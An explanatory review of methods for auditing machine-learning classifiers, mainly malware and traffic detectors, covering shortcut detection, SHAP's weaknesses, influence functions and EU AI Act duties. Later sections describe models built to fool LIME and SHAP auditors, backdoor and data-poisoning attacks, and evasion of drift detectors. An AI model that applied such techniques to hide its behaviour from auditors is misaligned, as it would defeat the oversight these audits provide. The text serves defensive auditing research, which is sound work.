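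### Which features predict the label?

A common measure of how well one feature predicts the label is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the feature X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all files are malicious, H(Y) is 1 bit. If 80% of the harmless files and 20% of the malicious ones are signed, knowing whether a file is signed leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

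The January 2026 paper *Bias in the Shadows* uses a version of this measure to look for shortcuts in encrypted traffic. Its tool, BiasSeeker, extracts the readable fields of each packet, such as addresses and timestamps, and ranks them by adjusted mutual information:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels. Without this correction, a field with a different value in every packet would seem to predict the label perfectly. A score of 0 means the field predicts no better than chance, and 1 means the field and the label determine each other.

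An expert then sorts the highest-ranked fields into three types, each with its own check:

- Identifiers include addresses, ports and server names. Researchers often use them to label traffic, so they can give the answer away. Fair tests usually leave them out.
- Absolute values include timestamps and sequence numbers, which can reveal the machine or session. The check converts them to relative values and measures how far the score drops. Timestamps in malware traffic showed the largest drop.
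- Fields unrelated to the task may depend on the network. One is the TCP window size, the amount of data a device will accept at once. Between a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one, its distribution differed by 2.36 on a standard measure (KL divergence), compared with 0.06 for packet length.

The researchers scored fields in 19 public datasets. On six of these, they compared two classifiers with and without certain fields. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, a neural network, as a percentage on three of the datasets:

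| Fields replaced with zeros | Malware and harmless apps, 20 classes | Ransomware, 10 classes | VPN and other traffic, 13 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 39.1 | 88.5 |
| Addresses and ports | 96.6 | 28.7 | 83.1 |
| Server names | 98.4 | 37.9 | 88.6 |
| Timestamps | 98.4 | 40.8 | 87.1 |
| Sequence numbers | 98.6 | 41.4 | 88.4 |
| Window size | 98.6 | 40.6 | 89.0 |

Hiding addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both classifiers on all six datasets. The researchers report the same for server names, but in their results hiding these sometimes raised accuracy. A drop in accuracy suggests that a classifier used the hidden fields, but not that it was wrong to use them. For example, a server name can be a sound way to identify an app but a poor way to identify malware, because malware can change the name.

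A shortcut that depends on a combination of two fields may not appear near the top of the ranking, although the researchers argue that any shortcut should, because it must share information with the label. Suppose one website supplied only malware in January and only harmless files in February, while another did the opposite. Neither the website nor the month predicts the label alone, but together they determine it.

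The score can also be low when a field has many values and there are few classes. If 1,000 equally active addresses each send only malicious or only harmless traffic, the address determines the label. But the address's entropy, H(X), is about 10 bits and the label's entropy, H(Y), is at most 1 bit, so the score is at most about 0.1.

### Shortcuts outside the feature list

A download site or recording date can act as a shortcut even if it isn't a feature, provided the model can infer it from the features it does receive. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose a method called G-AUDIT that measures this risk. They built it for medical data, but it works on images, text and tables. It gives each attribute A, such as a patient's age or the hospital, two scores:

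- Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, MI(A; Y).
- Detectability is MI(A; Â), where Â is another model's prediction of the attribute from the ordinary input.

An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. The auditor predicts each sample's attribute with a model trained on other samples, so that detectability doesn't reflect memorised samples.

The true class sometimes shapes the input, as malicious intent shapes a program. A model might then seem to detect the download site when it is only recognising malware. Drenkow and colleagues handle such cases by training a separate model within each class. They advise against this when the label depends on the input, because it can create a false link. Malware data partly fit both cases, since antivirus engines compute the labels from the files. On health records, the scores were similar with and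 without separate models for each class.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a set of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign, leaving out those with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
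| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions were the most likely shortcuts, possibly because they indicate the camera or clinic. A model could infer the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image. An audit of only patients' traits would have missed the year and the dimensions.

The other tests showed similar warning signs. One task was to recognise stigmatising language in doctors' notes. In two of its three versions, medical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex did. Relying on specialty can still lead to more errors for some groups than others, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were the absence of a value, such as a temperature reading.

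Utility scores of around 0.05 are hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker to the images, varied how well it predicted the label, and reversed that relationship in the test set. A marker about as predictive as the year lowered AUC by roughly 0.2. This is a worst case, because the marker was always visible and the relationship reversed completely.

G-AUDIT could treat a malware file's download site, date or publisher as an attribute, but Drenkow and colleagues did not test it on security data. It can't assess an attribute that nobody recorded. A feature that genuinely indicates malice also scores high on both measures, so someone who knows the field must judge the results.

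### Does the model depend on the feature?

An auditor can permute a feature by shuffling its values among the test samples, then count how many more errors the model makes. This takes little compute, but it can create combinations of values that no real file would have. The auditor can instead remove the feature and retrain the model. That shows whether a new model can perform well without the feature, but the original model may still have relied on it.

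Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, describe a tool called Trustee that helps an auditor decide which features to test. It turns a complex model into a small decision tree in four steps:

1. It replaces the true labels with the model's own verdicts, so that the tree learns to imitate the model.
2. It trains a tree on part of the data, finds samples where the tree and the model disagree, and adds extra copies of them for the next tree. It repeats this many times.
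3. It keeps the tree that best matches the model and cuts it down to the branches that cover the most samples.
4. It repeats the whole process and chooses the tree that agrees most with the others.

An expert then reads the tree. If the tree uses only a few features, the model may have learned a shortcut, or the task may be easy.

Jacobs and colleagues examined a neural network that reportedly separated VPN traffic from other traffic with precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A decision tree with just three decisions matched all its classifications. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same byte position held a protocol number in one class and part of a hardware address in the other.

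When Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes the tree used, the network's F1 stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.73 when they altered the first 64 bytes and to 0.40 when they altered the first 128. The network had many shortcuts, and the tree showed only some of them.

Another model, a random forest, seemed to detect Heartbleed perfectly. This attack exploits a flaw in encryption software to read a server's memory. In the tree that imitated the forest, one rule based on very large replies from the server identified every Heartbleed sample. The attacker in the recording had also kept connections open for an unusually long time. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection promptly, and the forest missed all of them. The replies were still about as large, so the forest should have caught them if it followed the tree's rule. The tree had matched the forest well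 on the recorded traffic but did not predict its behavior on the new attacks.

A third model used 4,480 features, each a single bit of a packet, and had an F1 of 0.999 on several types of attack. Its tree relied on "time to live", a counter whose value depends on the sender's operating system and the packet's route. The attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the model could use the counter to tell them apart. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other important ones, retraining the model each time. With only one field left, it still had an F1 of 0.990. Removing only one feature would have wrongly suggested that the model had not used a shortcut.

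*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee to improve its data. Trustee's decision trees showed that the models relied on time to live, so the team changed how it collected the traffic. The next trees revealed another shortcut, based on the initial window size in one direction. The team refined the collection again but could not guarantee that the final data had no other shortcuts.

### Editing the input

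An auditor can also change a feature in real inputs and see whether the verdict changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates such tests for text classifiers. A language model first proposes patterns in the text, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The method then keeps the patterns that predict a label both in one part of the data and in a separate part set aside for checking.

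The method then checks for signs that the classifier uses each pattern, such as choosing the associated label too often when that label is wrong. Finally, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the result. The method counts the pattern as a cause if removing it clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

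The main experiment used classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed nine of them for the language model BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither classifier depended on it. So a strong correlation in the data does not show that a model uses a feature.

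On two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to use words of praise or criticism. They ran this check on only one model.

Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment on toxic online comments is closer to security filtering. The edits confirmed all ten patterns when the method removed them together, and six involved words for identity groups. The researchers used the patterns to build balanced training data, then retrained BERT's last layer. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% for that group using hand-labelled groups.

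The method can find a shortcut only if someone can write it as a true-or-false test. An edit may also change more than the target pattern. In a check of 100 edited texts, the edits had changed the correct answer in six. When the method removes several patterns at once, the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each. The method would suit spam filters better than malware detectors, because rewriting an email is much easier than changing a program without breaking it.

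### An example: false alarms for small publishers

Suppose a detector raises 60 false alarms on 10,000 harmless files, a rate of 0.6%. It raises 18 of them on 9,000 files from large publishers (0.2%) and 42 on 1,000 files from small publishers (4.2%), a rate 21 times as high. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the small publishers' rate runs from about 3% to 5.5%.

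The auditor suspects that missing digital signatures explain the gap, and divides the files accordingly:

| Publisher | Signature | Harmless files | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 8,700 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Large | No | 300 | 15 | 5.0% |
| Small | Yes | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Small | No | 600 | 40 | 6.7% |

Unsigned files have a high rate whoever publishes them. If small publishers signed the same share of their files as large publishers do, and the rates in the table stayed the same, the small publishers' overall rate would be about 0.7%. This supports the auditor's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because unsigned files may also differ in other ways, such as how their authors built or packed them.

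The auditor therefore removes every signature feature and retrains the detector on the same files. Any text from certificates must go too, since the detectors that Mohammed and Zhang studied relied on fragments of it. The auditor also adjusts the threshold so that the new detector again raises 60 false alarms. Otherwise, a stricter threshold could shrink the gap by itself. With 60 alarms in total, equal rates would mean 54 for large publishers and six for small ones. These are three possible results:

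| Detector | False alarms, large | False alarms, small | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 (0.2%) | 42 (4.2%) | 92% |
| Retrained, result A | 50 (0.56%) | 10 (1.0%) | 91% |
| Retrained, result B | 48 (0.53%) | 12 (1.2%) | 80% |
| Retrained, result C | 20 (0.22%) | 40 (4.0%) | 92% |

Result A would mean the signature features caused most of the gap and did little to catch malware, so the company could drop them. In result B, they also caused most of the gap, but dropping them would let much more malware through, so the company might instead add harmless unsigned programs to the training data. Influence-directed feature removal corrects a lean towards one class, so it isn't designed to fix a gap between groups.

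Result C could mean that the signature wasn't the cause or that other features took its place. To check, the auditor can train a model to predict from the remaining features whether a file is signed, much as G-AUDIT measures detectability. If the model predicts this well, the auditor removes the features that model relied on and retrains the detector again.

The auditor can also test the original detector by signing copies of the 40 unsigned programs from small publishers that it flagged. If most of the signed copies pass, the detector was relying on the signature. Retraining several times without removing anything shows how much the gap varies by chance.

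The auditor should then repeat the comparison on files that appeared after training, because publishers' signing habits may change. The new sample must include enough files from small publishers to measure a low false-alarm rate reliably.

### Tracing decisions to training samples

If the signature is the cause, the auditor still has to find out which training files taught the detector to distrust unsigned programs. Retraining once without each file would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model with parameters θ that minimises its average error over n samples, removing a sample z changes the parameters by about

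Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the slope of the error on z, which shows how training on z alone would shift the parameters. H here is the curvature of the average error, not entropy, and it shows how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying Δθ by the slope of the error on a wrongly flagged file, ∇L(t)ᵀΔθ, estimates how much the error on that file would change if z were removed. A negative result means that removing z would reduce the error, so z is a suspect.

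For example, a very simple model might predict the share of unsigned files that are malicious. Eight of its ten training files are labelled malicious, so it predicts 0.8. If the auditor removes one of those eight, the formula gives a new prediction of 0.78. The exact answer is 7/9, or about 0.778.

Suppose an attacker uploaded five of the eight, and those five are harmless. Adding up their separate influences gives an estimate of 0.70 for the prediction without them, but the exact value is 3/5, or 0.60. Influence functions can therefore understate the effect of many similar files, which is a serious weakness against attacks such as Bi-Iocane that use near-copies.

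The formula also requires an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it doesn't apply directly to tree models such as LightGBM. For these, the auditor can list the training files that reach the same final branches as the wrongly flagged program. With any model, the auditor can also retrain without one source or one week of data at a time. If the gap between publishers falls from 4.0 percentage points to 0.5 only when the auditor leaves out a particular batch, that batch is the likely cause. But if two batches contain the same poison, removing either one may change little.

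Someone must then inspect the suspect files. Falsely labelled near-copies of harmless programs would suggest poisoning, while correctly labelled unsigned malware would suggest that the training set had too few harmless unsigned programs. The company can do this only if it has kept its training files with their sources, dates and original labels. It should also keep the files its ingestion filter rejected, since the filter may have removed harmless programs the detector needed.

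### Audit duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires parts of such an audit for systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to have suitable practices for collecting and labelling data and recording its origin. Developers must also look for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and work to prevent and reduce them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible.

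The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy and security, requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Neither article sets a numerical limit for error gaps or poisoned data. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15.

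The Act covers relatively few security products. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as police searches by face. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* shows that this entry leaves out software that only confirms people are who they claim to be. The list also includes certain uses in policing, employment and public services, so a welfare model like Amsterdam's would probably count as high-risk. Its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

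Malware detectors, spam filters and intrusion detectors are not on the list by name. They could still count as safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and aviation equipment.

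The new regulation also makes it easier to measure errors by group. Auditors may need sensitive data for this, such as ethnicity or health, but data protection law restricts its use. Companies that develop or use AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, may now process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards.

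## Can a feature audit be trusted?

The example audit of small publishers' files relied on unverified measurements. In practice, a feature attribution can identify the wrong feature, a company can hide what its model does, and legitimate data from a small group can look poisoned.

### Correlated features and SHAP

A Shapley value depends on what a model's output would be if some features were unknown. A detector needs a value for every feature, so SHAP has to supply values for the unknown ones. Interventional SHAP takes them from other files chosen at random, while conditional SHAP uses only files that match the known features. When features are correlated, the two methods can give different Shapley values for the same model and file.

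Suppose a detector uses only one feature, whether a file's bytes look random, which often means that the file is packed. Such files score 1 and all others score 0. Half of all files score 1. Another feature records a section name that a common packing tool leaves behind. The detector ignores this name, but 90% of the files that have it also have random-looking bytes. For a file with both properties, the expected scores are:

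| What SHAP treats as known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Section name | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Random-looking bytes | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Interventional SHAP assigns 0.5 to the bytes and 0 to the name, which the detector never uses. Conditional SHAP assigns the name 0.2, two-fifths of the total, because it averages the 0.4 the name adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second. The bytes get the remaining 0.3.

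The sign can change too. In another dataset, ordinary programs might use the same section name so often that only 20% of the files with it contain random-looking bytes. Conditional SHAP then assigns −0.15 to the name and 0.65 to the bytes, for the same detector and file. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by treating the two features as one group, since their values always add up to 0.5, but then can't tell which feature the detector uses.

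Interventional SHAP gives the better answer here, but, like permuting a feature, it can create combinations of feature values that no real file would have. The detector never trained on such combinations, so its scores for them may be unreliable.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove general versions of these results. If m features carry the same information and the detector uses one of them, conditional SHAP gives each 1/m of the credit. They also trained LightGBM and XGBoost detectors on three collections of Windows files: EMBER-2018, EMBER2024 and BODMAS. The detectors had an AUC of at least 0.95, so poor models can't explain the results. Groups of features such as byte frequencies and strings were clearly related.

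Another experiment, on EMBER-2018, added exact copies of existing features. When 20 features each had one copy, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit in LightGBM, close to the 50% expected from the proof. Across tests with up to 100 copies per feature group, the average loss was about 45% for LightGBM and 38% for XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups losing more than 80% of their credit and others gaining credit. Detection performance did not change.

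This experiment is weaker evidence than the proofs. Mohseni and colleagues say they kept the detectors fixed, but they attribute the results to which copies the decision trees split on. A tree can split on a copy only if the copy was there during training, so the detectors probably did use the copies. If so, the experiment shows that near-duplicates can make an important feature look minor, but not that SHAP assigned importance to features the detectors did not use. The experiment also did not produce a reversed sign on real malware.

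They recommend using SHAP as a limited diagnostic, stating which data its values assume, and validating its results with knowledge of malware. They don't detail that validation, but an auditor could use the editing and retraining tests already described, treating closely related features as one.

### Criteria for explanations in security

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, propose six criteria for judging an explanation method:

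- **Descriptive accuracy:** removing the features it ranks highest quickly lowers the model's score for its original verdict.
- **Sparsity:** it gives weight to few features, because an analyst can't check thousands.
- **Completeness:** it produces a usable explanation for every input.
- **Stability:** repeated runs pick the same top features.
- **Efficiency:** it is fast enough not to hold up an analyst.
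- **Robustness:** an attacker can't change the explanation independently of the verdict.

They compared six methods on four neural networks that detect Android malware, malicious PDF files or vulnerable code. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP all observe how the model responds to altered copies of an input. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to those responses. The other three methods use the network's internal parameters. The figures are averages over the four networks:

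| Method | Score as top features are removed (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs (1 is identical) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.05 |

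None of the six methods was robust, and LIME, LEMNA and SHAP also failed on completeness. These three need random changes that alter the detector's verdict, but such changes rarely make a harmless app look like malware. In one Android detector, only 31% of harmless apps produced enough changed verdicts for a usable explanation. SHAP gave every feature of one harmless app a value of zero.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, but both are designed for neural networks and don't suit tree models such as LightGBM. SHAP's low stability in their tests came from random sampling. A version of SHAP for tree models calculates its values directly from the trees, so it should be more stable. Even a stable method, though, can give the same misleading answer every time.

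An outside auditor without access to a network's parameters can train a substitute network on the original's outputs and explain the substitute instead. When Warnecke and colleagues tried this, the two networks shared about 70% of their ten most important features for Android malware and 55% for PDF files.

### Hiding a feature from the auditor

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by running the model on altered copies of a record, many of which look unlike any real record. A dishonest company can exploit this by building a model that decides real cases on a forbidden feature but produces harmless-looking outputs for the copies. Because the explanation depends only on those outputs, it can miss the forbidden feature.

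Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this with classifiers that based every real decision on race or gender alone. They counted how often a harmless feature displaced the real one as the most important in the explanation:

| Dataset | Feature really used | Displaced in LIME | Displaced in SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
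| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models built to deceive SHAP matched the original classifiers on only 75% to 91% of real records, while those built to deceive LIME matched them on all real records. A model built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. Deceiving either tool requires control of the model, which the supplier of a fraud score has but a criminal who only uploads files normally does not.

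Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, proposed a defence in which the auditor collects reference records independently. The defence checks whether the model treats the altered copies the way it treats similar real records, and leaves suspicious copies out of the explanation. On the same three datasets, it detected every deception without a false alarm and largely restored the original explanations. But that required an alarm threshold between 0 and 0.12 for SHAP, and between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. An auditor who had to choose the LIME threshold in advance could easily miss that narrow range.

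*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes a family of attacks that need no knowledge of the data, and proves that exact Shapley values can't detect them. The approximations that auditors use in practice can sometimes detect these attacks.

A company may be able to mislead an auditor without a deceptive model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income-prediction model fixed and changed only how they presented its features to SHAP. Grouping ages into 12 ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance in the explanation of one person's result. Merging two racial categories could reduce the apparent importance of race almost to zero. These are ordinary steps in preparing data, so they would not look suspicious. An auditor can avoid this problem by obtaining the original feature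 values and calculating the explanation independently.

### Attacks on drift detectors

When a drift detector flags unusual files for analysts to check, an attacker must get malware past the classifier and keep it from being flagged. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* tested whether attackers could do both. The attackers knew 10% of the original training data but lacked full access to the models. In the poisoning tests, they could add harmless programs to the training data but could not change labels. In most tests, analysts checked the 500 most unusual files out of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps.

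The strongest poisoning attacks got at least 87% of the altered malware classified as harmless when they faced only the classifier. When they also faced a drift detector, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful, because the detector learned to separate the altered files from ordinary harmless ones, which made them look more unusual. Attackers who planned using their own imitation of the drift detector's model did not always do better than those who had imitated only the classifier.

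The experiments edited feature values and did not build working files. They also assumed that every file added during retraining was poisoned, which favoured the attacker. The results suggest that a second model with a different purpose can make an attack harder, but they don't show that a drift detector is safe.

### When honest data look like poison

Suppose 40 harmless programs arrive in one week, all with a header value the company has never seen. An attacker may have planted the value as a trigger, or a small software firm may have adopted a new build tool. In a model that flags suspicious logins, a similar cluster might come from customers who use screen readers. In all these cases, the samples are rare, similar to one another and correctly labelled, so an auditor can't determine the cause from the feature values alone.

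Deleting the samples would remove the trigger if there was an attack. Otherwise, it would remove the examples that teach the model that the build tool or screen reader is harmless. People who use that software would then probably face more false alarms, which would widen the error gap between groups.

Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this effect with photographs of birds and faces. They poisoned 1% or 2% of the training images and applied EPIC, a defence that removes images whose effect on training is unlike that of others. It removed most of the poison, but also most of the smallest honest group, such as blond men in the face photographs. They compared this with a version that they prevented from removing any image from a small group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for whichever group the model serves worst:

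| Images and attack | Worst group, small groups protected | Worst group, normal defence | All images, small groups protected | All images, normal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Birds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Birds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Faces, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

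The drops for the bird images are about as large as the variation between the three runs, so only the result for faces is clear. Worst-group accuracy on faces fell by 14 points, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

Methods that help small groups can have the opposite problem. One such method trains a model, finds the images the model gets wrong, and gives those images extra weight in a second round of training. On the poisoned face photographs, the method gave extra weight to 97% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poison. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison from getting extra weight. Combining this kind of method with a poisoning defence did not resolve the conflict between helping small groups and resisting poison.

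Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, some mislabelled poison is harder for a model to fit than any honest group. Giving extra weight to the hardest samples will then favour the poison. The proof doesn't rule out a filter that removes the poison and stops before it reaches the honest group, but EPIC removed both at similar rates.

Other evidence suggests that the conflict varies with the data and the filter. *Picket* (2020) tested an outlier filter on two datasets about people and compared how much clean data it kept from larger and smaller groups. For most sensitive traits the gap was below 5 percentage points, though it was larger for some. Even a small gap can matter, because a filter that keeps 95% of one group's records and 90% of another's deletes twice as large a share of the second group's. In tests on COMPAS and census data, *FR-Train* (2020)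 found that filtering the data before applying a fairness method did not always help, and could reduce both accuracy and fairness.

None of these experiments used malware or network traffic. Security filters could easily have a similar effect, since Dolejš and colleagues' ingestion filter rejected 15.5% of clean files. A company that records each file's publisher could measure the effect simply by comparing rejection rates across publishers.

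### The case for auditing anyway

An audit can use several methods, so a problem goes undetected only if all of them miss it. If three checks each miss 30% of problems, and do so independently, fewer than 3% of problems get past all three. But if the checks all rely on the same antivirus labels, one false label can make every check miss the same problem.

An independent count of decisions by race would have exposed the deceptive COMPAS model that Slack and colleagues built. The original classifier rated every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The version that produced misleading SHAP explanations still made the same decision as the original in 91% of cases. Given the dataset's racial mix, the count would have shown a statistical parity difference of at least about 0.8.

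Using several explanation methods gives less protection. The deception aimed at LIME failed against SHAP, but *The Unseen Hand* (2026) cites later work on models that hide unfairness from multiple explanation methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that such deception is possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. Counting decisions can also miss a backdoor, because a backdoor has no effect on test samples that lack the trigger.

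Trusted reference data can help with both problems if the sample covers small groups. According to Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, leading defences of this kind use between 10 and 1,000 clean samples. A random sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of containing none from a group that makes up 1% of all files. The auditor should therefore collect a minimum number of files from each group. Files from rare groups may be hard to find, and someone has to check that all the files are clean.

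Knowing where programs came from can help a company distinguish a trigger from a new product. If the 40 programs come from a firm that confirms using a new build tool, the company has a good reason to keep them. If they come from unconnected new accounts, the company should look more closely. However, an attacker could pose as several small firms.

A company can also test suspect samples by retraining without them. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes a defence against poison that lies too close to clean data for standard outlier filters to detect. The defence removes a set of suspect samples, retrains the model, and checks whether accuracy and fairness improve on clean validation data. Because it measures fairness, this test could detect a filter that harms a small group, if the validation data include that group.

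The company could add the header value to copies of known malware and see whether the detector lets them through. If it does, the value is dangerous whether or not anyone planted it. The company could then keep the small firm's 40 programs in the training data and add the altered malware, labeled as malware. That should weaken the false link between the header value and safe software.

Few of these safeguards have been tested against an attacker who knows about them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks designed to get poisoned data past five outlier filters. Slack and colleagues reported results for similar tests of LIME and SHAP. Attackers who imitated a drift detector had mixed success. Carmichael and Scheirer tested their reference-data defence against the original deception, but not against one redesigned to defeat the defence. Provenance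 checks and retraining without one batch at a time seem to be untested in this way. An attacker who expected batch-by-batch retraining could spread the poison over many batches.

Carmichael and Scheirer also assume that the company doesn't know when the audit takes place or which explanation method the auditor uses. An auditor can make that assumption more realistic by choosing the dates, methods and test records independently and keeping them secret until the audit is over.
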